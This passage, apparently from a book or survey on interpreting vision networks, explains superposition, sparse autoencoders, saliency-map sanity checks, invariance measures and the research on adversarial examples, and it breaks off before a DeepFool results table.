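Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer units and then recover them. With two units and five features that were almost always present, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without rectification at the output stored only as many features as they had units.

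Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features can lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two units. Each unit then responds to both features, although there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

### Searching for directions with a sparse autoencoder

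If features lie along directions that don't match the units, researchers have to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this without labels, and each entry in its dictionary is a direction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a common version called TopK:

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*)),  *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

The encoder subtracts a learned offset *b* from the representation *x* and computes a score for every dictionary entry. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction, sums the results and adds *b* back. Training adjusts the weights and the offset to bring the reconstruction *x̂* as close as possible to *x*.

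For the three-feature example, a perfect dictionary would contain the three directions in the table. Given the representation (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder would compute scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. With *k* = 1, the encoder would keep only the second score, and the decoder would return (−0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder would therefore identify feature B even though neither unit isolates it.

Older versions enforce sparsity by penalizing the sum of the scores. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) points out that this penalty suppresses weaker features. TopK avoids the penalty, but the researcher has to choose both *k* and the dictionary size. The number of features an autoencoder returns is therefore not a count of the features in the network.

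### Features found in vision models

In the transformer study, people rated autoencoder features as easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer, without knowing which was which. The autoencoders read the transformer's residual stream, the running set of values that each layer reads and adds to. Elhage and colleagues give this stream as an example of a representation without a privileged basis, so its individual coordinates may have been a weak baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no such advantage for autoencoder features with their automated score.

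Some of the features form families. In the second layer of one transformer, some features each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered every angle. Others each responded to a particular row, column or patch, whatever it contained, and together they covered the whole image. Features in the middle layers, such as one for the narrow space between two objects, were harder to describe.

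The same study gives stronger evidence by measuring how much of a class score a small selection of features preserves by itself. The researchers selected the features in each layer that contributed most to the score, and selected neurons in the same way. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the features preserved 94.1% of the score in a transformer trained on labelled images, and the neurons preserved 61.4%. For CLIP, the figures were 82.3% and 32.4%.

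Researchers have also changed features to see how this affects the label. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18, using a small set of ImageNet classes. Weakening a feature associated with churches reduced accuracy on that class to nearly zero and had little effect on the others. A "tower" feature responded to both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps, but weakening it lowered accuracy only for petrol pumps. Flovik suggests this is because the classifier can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass.

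This edit removes a direction only approximately. It shrinks the weights leaving each unit according to how much the feature uses that unit, so anything else the unit encodes becomes weaker too. The small effect on other classes suggests that this did little harm with so few classes, but the side effects were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

Interventions can also help people name a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes giving a vision encoder a blank white image, activating one feature, and asking the connected language model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, the description can't come from something that merely appeared alongside the feature in the photographs that activate it most, although the language model may still describe the feature badly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*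 (2025) reports that activating features in an image generator can steer the images it produces.

Many evaluations still depend on the images that most activate a feature. *Beyond the Hard Budget* uses a Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar those images are to one another. The cat-and-car direction could score high, so a high score means more if random directions in the same layer score lower.

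### Error, dead features and unstable dictionaries

The features describe the autoencoder's reconstruction, which always differs somewhat from the original representation. In the transformer study, the researchers accepted only autoencoders that left less than 15% of a layer's variance unexplained. The unexplained part could still matter to the classifier, because variance doesn't measure how much the class scores depend on the activations. So failing to find a feature in the dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

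Some dictionary entries, called dead features, never become active for any image. They make the dictionary smaller than it appears and complicate comparisons between autoencoders. Studies disagree about whether TopK autoencoders give more repeatable results than those with a sparsity penalty. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention in *Ablating Archetypes* that different numbers of dead features may partly explain the disagreement.

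The features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model, changing only the random start. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

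Brzozowski and Chung measured the same problem in DINOv2, using patches from photographs of rabbits. They matched the entries of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible, then averaged one minus the cosine of the angle between the paired directions. Two ordinary TopK autoencoders scored 0.433, where 0 would mean identical dictionaries. These autoencoders explained only about 57% of the variance, so this is a less favourable case than the transformer study.

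An earlier proposal, the archetypal autoencoder, seemed to solve the problem by requiring every dictionary entry to be a blend of typical representations. It scored 0.243 in the same test, but its training runs all began with the same dictionary. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary autoencoders that shared start, their runs agreed more closely, scoring 0.068. The agreement therefore came from the starting point, and the blending requirement reduced it. This vision test covers only one class of image, and longer training might change the ranking.

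Two different dictionaries may describe the same part of a representation. Suppose a layer encodes hue as a position in a plane. One autoencoder might divide the plane into red, green and blue, and another into orange, cyan and violet. None of their entries would match, although both autoencoders had found the plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

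Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The features that reappeared across training runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features each had little effect. Together, though, they reflected low-dimensional structure that also reappeared, but that the autoencoders divided up differently in each run. Comparing dictionaries entry by entry can therefore make two runs look more different than they are.

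## Measuring how activations change around an image

The images that most excite a unit show only where its activation peaks. To learn how far an image can change before the activation falls, or which changes affect the class score, researchers alter the image in a known way and record the activations again, or use derivatives to calculate the effect of small changes.

### Shifting, resizing and rotating

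A unit that is always active is perfectly stable, but it detects nothing. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, therefore devised a score that rewards a unit for being selective as well as stable. They set a threshold for each unit so that about 1% of random inputs push it above the threshold, or make it "fire". They then take the inputs that excite the unit most, transform them slightly, and count how often it still fires. The score is

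*S* = *L* / *G*

where *L* is the fraction of transformed inputs that make the unit fire and *G* is the fraction of random inputs that do. With *G* at 1%, a unit that fires for every transformed input scores 100, and one that fires no more often than for random inputs scores 1.

Some of the transformed inputs were striped patterns that the researchers shifted or turned. For others, they took a patch that excited the unit from a video filmed at 60 frames per second, then looked at the same position up to five frames earlier or later. This let them test changes that are hard to synthesise, such as an object turning in depth.

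The tested networks had learned from outdoor photographs without labels, so none was a classifier. In a two-layer convolutional network, the score for shifts in the videos rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second, and the score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Part of the increase may be because second-layer units cover regions 31 pixels across, compared with 11 in the first layer, so the same movement is smaller relative to the region.

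Networks without convolution gained much less from depth. The researchers retrained the best network of each depth 100 times, which confirmed that the gain was real but small. Deeper networks were slightly less stable under shifts but more stable under rotation.

Zeiler and Fergus made similar measurements on a trained ImageNet classifier. They shifted, resized and rotated five photographs by increasing amounts, and plotted how far the representation moved from that of the original photograph. Small changes had a large effect in the first layer. In the seventh, the last layer before the class scores, the effect was smaller and grew roughly in proportion to the shift or the change in size. The classifier's output was stable when the photographs were shifted or resized, but usually not when they were rotated, except for objects that look similar when turned.

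So the label can stay the same while the representation just below it keeps changing. The final weights must be largely insensitive to those changes, so a stable label is weak evidence of an invariant representation. Five photographs are too few to characterise a network. A decade later, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) still wrote in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that nobody had characterised the invariances of most models.

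### Covering part of an image

Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. One photograph shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The top label is "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changes to "tennis ball" when the square covers the dog's face and not the ball. The classifier was evidently using the dog itself, not just its surroundings.

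They also recorded the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. In a picture of a car, this channel responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the classifier was sensitive to the dog. An explanation of the most active channel can therefore miss the part of the image that determines the label.

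Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and checked whether each activation changed in the same direction for every dog. They scored disagreement, so lower numbers mean more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, covering an eye or the nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. The network seems to treat a left eye in one photograph somewhat like a left eye in another, although it was never trained to match parts. In the seventh layer the difference nearly disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, compared with 0.073), perhaps because that layer is separating breeds.

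A grey square has edges of its own and rarely appears in photographs, so some of the change in output may come from the square and not from what it hides.

### The gradient as a local model

Occlusion requires running the network once for every position of the square, whereas a single gradient covers every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient to build a linear model of the class score, which is a weighted sum of the pixels. This model holds only near the photograph, as the rectified two-pixel score, max(0, 3*a*) + max(0, 4*b*), shows. At the image (1, −0.5), the score is 3 and the gradient is (3, 0), so the linear model predicts 3*a*. If we raise the second pixel to −0.1, the score stays at 3, as the linear model predicts. If we raise it to 0.5, the score rises to 5, but the linear model still predicts 3.

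Simonyan and colleagues turn the gradient into a picture by taking the absolute value of each entry and keeping the largest of the three values for each colour pixel. If a pixel's entries are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, its value in the picture is 0.7. The result is a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most.

The pixel to which a score is most sensitive may not contribute the most to it. For the linear score 3*a* + 4*b* and the image (1, 0.5), the saliency map ranks the second pixel higher because its gradient is 4, compared with 3 for the first. But the first pixel contributes 3 to the score and the second only 2. Several later methods therefore multiply the gradient by the input.

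Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although they had trained the network only on class labels. Because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they also used colour. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. They then used a standard segmentation program to divide the image into object and background, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object.

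Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions. Their own entry the year before, which also used such positions, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. The maps contain information about where objects are. The 46.4% error also depends on the colour step and on the network's guesses. All five guesses missed the correct class for 17.7% of validation photographs.

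### Fitting a simple model to altered copies

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced another kind of local model, LIME, in 2016. LIME divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies with different superpixels hidden. It runs the copies through the classifier, then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to predict the classifier's output based on which superpixels are visible. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The superpixels with the largest weights form the explanation. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when gradients are unavailable.

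Hiding several parts of an image at once can reveal evidence that hiding one square at a time can miss. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it can see either eye of a dog and 0 if it can see neither. Covering one eye doesn't change the output, so occlusion suggests that neither eye matters. If we fit a weighted sum to all four combinations of visible and hidden eyes, counting them equally, each eye gets a weight of 0.5. But the fit is inexact. It predicts 1.25 instead of 1 when both eyes are visible and 0.25 instead of 0 when neither is, because a weighted sum adds the same amount for each visible eye, whether or not the other is visible.

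In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) group LIME with saliency maps as methods that explain the decision for one image. But saliency maps use gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes to pixels, while LIME uses altered copies of the image that may lack half the picture. Because these changes differ so much in size, the two methods can disagree about the same photograph without either being wrong.

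### Maps from networks with random weights

An edge detector can outline a bird without using a network, so a saliency map's outline of the bird can look convincing without explaining the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the class scores and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't help find faults in what the network learned.

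The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM adds up the channel maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by the average gradient of the class score. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. This method changes how the gradient passes back through a rectifier, keeping a signal only if both it and the forward value are positive. In the earlier example, with forward values of 2, −1 and 3 and returning signals of −4, 5 and 6, it keeps only the 6.

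Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. One of them, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over images between a blank baseline and the photograph before multiplying. With the top layers randomised, a person could still make out the bird in its maps, but the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomisation fell to almost zero. The bird remains visible because the averaged gradient is multiplied by the photograph. On MNIST, where the background is zero, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights are.

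Even in an untrained network, the plain gradient can show edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3-by-3 filter, rectifies the result and sums it over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby rectifiers are on. In a uniform area they are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge some are on and others off, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map.

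### Objections to the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a method may fail a sanity check because the task is too easy. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A map of a random network may well do the same, in which case comparing the two maps doesn't test the method.

They built tasks in which the right answer is known and isn't just everything visible in the image. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso when the network was trained and both objects when the network was random. These are example maps judged by eye, but they are enough to show that the method can depend on the weights, which refutes the claim that its maps never change.

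*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises how these checks are scored. A method that outputs fresh random noise would score extremely well, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Plain gradients in rectified networks are noisy, which may be partly why they pass the checks.

They also show that randomising the top of a network should leave part of a good map unchanged. The network is *g*(φ(*x*)), where φ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and *g* is the randomised top. If φ(*x*) does not depend on a patch of lake, neither does the output, whatever *g* is, so the lake should stay dark in the map. In a ResNet, each block also adds its input to its output, so much of the signal bypasses a randomised layer. Randomising a layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores clearly correlated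 with the original scores.

Binder and colleagues then ranked methods by how well their maps predict the effect of covering parts of the image with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. I find this the most damaging objection for anyone choosing a method, since predicting the effect of a change is a large part of a map's purpose. But it doesn't justify using a map that is identical for trained and untrained networks on the image in question.

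### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the randomisation tests on new methods, but they disagree about how much passing them proves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new design's maps change greatly under randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because a method that produced random noise would also pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among others because of its known shortcomings, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

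The result can also depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared the maps built into a vision transformer before and after randomisation. The overlap between the most important 10% of patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give, but the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative values. If all the values in two maps lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their cosine is at least 0.98, whatever the order of the patches.

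LIME has the same problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares LIME's maps for trained and fully randomised networks. For VGG-16 and a vision transformer, the ranking of pixels changed greatly, but a measure based on the edges in the maps still gave a correlation of about 0.86. LIME computes its superpixels from the photograph, so their outlines don't depend on the network.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a different check, which tests whether the map changes when the image's pixels are shuffled. An edge detector would pass easily even though it ignores the network, so the check can show that a method responds to the image but can't replace a test of whether it responds to the network.

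### Curvature around a preferred stimulus

The gradient is of little use at a unit's preferred stimulus, because the activation is at its peak there and has zero slope in every direction that keeps the image's length fixed. The directions differ in how quickly the activation falls as we move away from the peak. The second derivatives measure this, and the Hessian is the matrix of all these derivatives.

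Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, study invariance in units whose activation is a quadratic function of the pixels. They look for the directions in which the activation falls most slowly from its peak. They point out that a strict definition of invariance, which requires the activation not to change, is useless here. At the peak, the activation normally falls in every direction. Almost anywhere else, too many directions would qualify, because a very small step in any direction at right angles to the slope leaves the activation essentially unchanged.

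Suppose a unit has the activation 5*a*² + 4.5*b*² + *c*² for images (*a*, *b*, *c*) of length 1. Its preferred stimulus is (1, 0, 0), with an activation of 5, and its Hessian is diagonal with entries 10, 9 and 2. Because the unit has no linear term, the curvature at this stimulus along the sphere of permitted images is the Hessian entry for the new direction minus the largest entry. This gives 9 − 10 = −1 towards *b* and 2 − 10 = −8 towards *c*. Turning the image all the way to (0, 1, 0) only lowers the activation to 4.5, or 90% of the maximum, while turning it just 30 degrees towards *c* lowers it to 4, or 80%.

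Berkes and Wiskott made short films by moving the stimulus in each direction until the activation fell below 80% of its starting value or the image was 90 degrees from the starting image. Their units were models of cells in the visual cortex and preferred striped patches. In one unit, sliding the stripes sideways kept 99.6% of the activation at 90 degrees, while rotating them brought it below 80% at 55 degrees. They also compared the curvatures with those of random quadratic functions, since some directions will be fairly flat by chance, and judged 28% of the invariances significant.

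*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* extends the method to other networks by computing the Hessian numerically at the preferred stimulus. It accompanies the 2010 paper *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, by Le, Ngiam and colleagues, on a design that lets neighbouring positions use different filters. One unit responded most to a striped patch, and its activation changed little when the patch was shifted, rotated or rescaled. Its activation fell fastest when the edges of the stripes turned in opposite directions, so a strong response apparently required parallel edges. Some units with random weights also responded most to stripes, but their invariances were messy, which the preferred stimulus alone would not have shown.

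Zeiler and Fergus objected that the invariances of higher layers are too complex for a quadratic approximation. The approximation has a more basic problem in networks made only of weighted sums, rectification and max pooling. Each activation in such a network is a linear function of the pixels until a rectifier turns on or off or max pooling selects a different input. The Hessian is therefore zero almost everywhere, and at a smooth peak the activation curves equally in all permitted directions. Differences between directions appear only after larger steps. Le and colleagues avoided this problem because their units use squares and square roots.

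### Searching for many different images

Zeiler and Fergus preferred to look at several photographs that excite a unit, which assumes nothing about the shape of the peak but finds only what the collection contains. Cadena and colleagues synthesised varied images instead. They search for a batch of images *x*₁ to *xₙ* that maximises

Σ*a*(*xᵢ*) + α Σ log *P*(*xᵢ*) + λ min *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

The first term raises the unit's activation *a*, and the second favours natural-looking images. The third pushes apart the two most similar images in the batch, with *d* measured on the activations of the preceding convolutional layer. The researchers increase λ as far as they can while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

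If a unit responds equally to stripes in any position, maximising the smallest distance between images spreads them evenly across those positions. A search that maximised the average distance could put half the images at one position and half at the opposite one, and miss everything in between.

The researchers first tried this on a model cell that reaches at least 80% of its maximum activation for stripes in any position but responds slightly more strongly to one position. Four of six searches ended at that position without the third term, but the images covered all positions when the researchers included it.

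They then applied the method to VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. In one layer with 256 channels, the third term increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100 while reducing the activation by no more than 10%. The same network with random weights showed much less of this tolerance, so training must have produced most of it.

Some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded to a shape only in a particular place, but still did so after small deformations and changes of colour. To check the texture units, the researchers synthesised an image twice as wide as the unit's receptive field and confirmed that crops from anywhere in it excited the unit. For the shape units, they averaged pairs of synthesised images and found that the blends still excited the units. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, had almost no such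 texture units in the corresponding layers.

These were early and middle layers, so the results don't show whether the method can map the higher-layer invariances that Zeiler and Fergus had in mind. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán examined class units, using a learned image generator and choosing how strongly each image should excite the unit. For the "volcano" unit of CaffeNet, images with high and low activations all showed volcanoes, but the high ones had more lava and smoke. Searching only for the maximum would not have shown that the unit also responds, less strongly, to a volcano without lava and smoke. But some of the lava and smoke may come from the generator, as with the grass around the lawn mower.

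## Searching near an image for misclassified images

Szegedy and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it, rather than choosing the change in advance, as researchers do when they shift a photograph or cover part of it. They were testing the common expectation that if a classifier labels an image correctly, it should give the same label to every image close enough to it. In symbols, there should be a small radius ε such that *x* + *r* has the same label as *x* whenever the change *r* is shorter than ε. Some such radius nearly always exists, because a network's scores change continuously with the pixels. The expectation is that the radius is large enough to include changes too small for people to see.

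### The nearest image with a chosen label

For an image *x* whose *m* pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label *l*, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where *f* gives the predicted label. The condition on the label is awkward for a gradient method because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. They therefore replaced it with the training loss for *l*, which falls smoothly as the probability of *l* rises:

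minimise *c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) subject to *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses recent gradients to estimate curvature, and repeated it for different values of *c*. If *c* is too large, the change stays short but the label doesn't appear. If *c* is too small, the label appears but the change is longer than it needs to be. The best value is the one at which the label only just appears. (The paper asks for the smallest *c* that yields the label, but with the formula written this way, the largest gives the shortest change.)

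The method would find the nearest misclassified image if the loss were convex, meaning that it had a single valley. A network's loss isn't convex, so the image the method finds may not be the nearest.

The search succeeded for every image tried. For AlexNet, it turned 64 correctly labelled photographs into images that the network classified as "ostrich". The distortion, measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, averaged 0.0065. That is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The altered photographs look the same as the originals.

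On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as strong, made the digits hard for people to read but still left accuracy at 51%. Randomly sampling images around a digit would therefore be a very poor way to find these errors.

### Errors that carry over to other networks

An error this close to an image could be an accident of one training run. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C have the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They altered the test images until one network misclassified all of them, then tested the other two networks on the altered images. They repeated the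 test with each change enlarged to a distortion of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of images each network got wrong.

| Test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered for A | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Altered for B | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Altered for C | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Altered for A, lengthened to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Altered for B, lengthened to 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
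| Altered for C, lengthened to 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The shortest changes transferred only modestly, because each stops just past the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly farther out. The lengthened changes are a better test of whether the same direction leads to errors in different networks. They raised the error to between 22% and 50% on networks trained on entirely different images, while noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Transfer was much stronger between A and B, so for these three small networks, sharing the training images mattered more than sharing the design.

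The comparison with noise is essential because a high error rate on altered images doesn't by itself show transfer. In another experiment, a linear classifier trained with a very strong penalty on its weights misclassified between 21% and 25% of the images altered for three other networks, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

### A bound from the weights

These searches find errors one image at a time. Szegedy and colleagues also used the weights to calculate a limit on how much a network can amplify any change. For each layer, they looked for a number *L*ₖ such that

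‖φₖ(*x*) − φₖ(*x* + *r*)‖ ≤ *L*ₖ‖*r*‖

for every input *x* and every change *r*, where φₖ computes the layer's output from its input. If the layer computes weighted sums, *L*ₖ is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Rectification can't increase a distance. For example, 2 and −1 are 3 apart, but after rectification they become 2 and 0, which are 2 apart. Max pooling can't increase a distance either.

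Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole stack. The published values for AlexNet are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. Their product is about 793,000. This figure leaves out the bounds of AlexNet's normalisation layers.

A small product would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist within some distance of an image, but at 793,000 the guarantee is practically useless. If the top class leads by 16 points, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only for changes shorter than 16 / (√2 × 793,000), or about 0.000014. The √2 appears because a lead is the difference between two scores. Changing one pixel value by a single brightness step has a length of 0.0039, about 275 times that limit.

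The large product doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, either, as Szegedy and colleagues point out. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every positive input unchanged. Two layers can stretch an input by the full product only if the direction the first stretches most is also the direction the second stretches most, and the calculation doesn't check this. The researchers suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound to the training loss.

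### Pockets or directions

It is puzzling that a classifier can label new photographs well and still mislabel images very close to nearly all of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" that are extremely improbable, so they hardly ever turn up in a test set, but dense, so one lies near virtually every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational.

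The comparison with the rational numbers can't be exact, because the rationals don't fill any interval, however small. A classifier's scores change continuously, so if a wrong class scores strictly highest for an image, all images close enough to it get the same wrong label. There could still be small pockets of misclassified images near every photograph.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed nearly the opposite explanation, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. At the time, researchers commonly thought of deep networks as highly non-linear, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

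A linear score for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If we raise each input by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lower it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, every input adds 0.0001 to the score, for a total of about 15. If we choose the signs of the changes at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.04. No pixel value changes by more than 0.01 in either case. With only the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit, the first change would move the score by about 0.08.

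Making all the weights smaller wouldn't help, because it would shrink the original score as well. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, give a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. For a linear score with *n* inputs and no constant term, most images of length √*n* have a score about as large as the length of the weight vector. A step of length 1 along the weights changes the score by exactly the length of the weight vector. A change about 1/√*n* times as long as the image is therefore often enough to reverse the sign of the score. With 150,528 inputs, that is 0.26% of the image's length.

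### One step along the gradient

If networks are nearly linear around an image, a single gradient should be enough to find an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇*J*)

Here *J* is the training loss for the correct label, and its gradient is with respect to the pixels. Each pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. In a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the same limit per pixel raises the loss more.

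On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A change of 0.25 is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank.

Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a digit steadily along the same direction and plotted the ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. This suggests that the errors do not lie in small pockets, since moving a little farther should then have brought the right label back.

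The earlier MNIST results fit this account too. An average distortion of 0.062 was enough to make a linear classifier with a weak penalty on its weights misclassify images. This was about the same distortion as for the networks with hidden layers, so extreme non-linearity can't be necessary for these errors. Increasing the penalty raised the distortion to 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

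The linear account would also explain transfer. On this account, a change only has to be large enough and point roughly along a second network's gradient to make that network misclassify the image too. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, one change can work on many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random choices during training. When images were altered to make just one of the twelve misclassify them, the averaged output was still wrong 87.9% of the time.

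They also checked whether different classifiers make the same mistakes, using images altered to fool a maxout network. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which responds only to images near stored examples, matched the maxout network's wrong class in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

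### How straight is the path?

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the assumption behind this account is false. A rectified network consists of many linear pieces, and the study counted the pieces along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and it tended to cross more than a line in a random direction did.

It does rule out the strict version, in which the image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece. A weaker version could still hold, because the score can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many pieces. If a score rises through 100 pieces whose slopes all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, treating it as a straight line gives an error of at most 10%. Testing the weaker version would require measuring how much the slope changes along the path, as well as counting the pieces.

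Montanari and Wu need only this weaker kind of linearity, and only along the gradient. They study fully connected networks with random weights and prove that, as the number of inputs and the layer widths grow, a step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with a probability approaching 1. The step also becomes vanishingly short compared with the image. Earlier proofs limited how wide the layers could be.

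These networks have learned nothing, so overfitting can't cause their sensitivity. But an untrained network doesn't yet classify images correctly, so a change in its output isn't a new error, and training might make it more or less sensitive. The proof shows only that the sensitivity exists before training, so the features a network learns later might still help explain why trained networks are sensitive.

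### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The fast gradient sign method takes a step of fixed size, so it shows whether an error exists within reach but not how near the closest one is. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the linear approximation into a way to estimate that distance:

1. For every other class, compute how far its score is behind the current class's score, and the gradient of that gap.
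2. Divide the gap by the length of its gradient, which gives the distance to that class's boundary if the scores are linear.
3. Move the image to the nearest of these boundaries.
4. Repeat from the new image until the label changes.

The runner-up class may not have the nearest boundary. If one class is 2 points behind and the gradient of the gap has length 4, its boundary is 0.5 away. If another class is 5 points behind but the gradient of its gap has length 20, its boundary is only 0.25 away. For the linear two-pixel score 3*a* + 4*b*, the method reaches the boundary from (1, 0.5) in one step of (−0.6, −0.8), which is the shortest possible change. For a network, it usually finds a short change but can miss the shortest.

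The table shows the average length of the change divided by the length of the image. The last column gives 1/√*n*, the rough estimate for a linear score.

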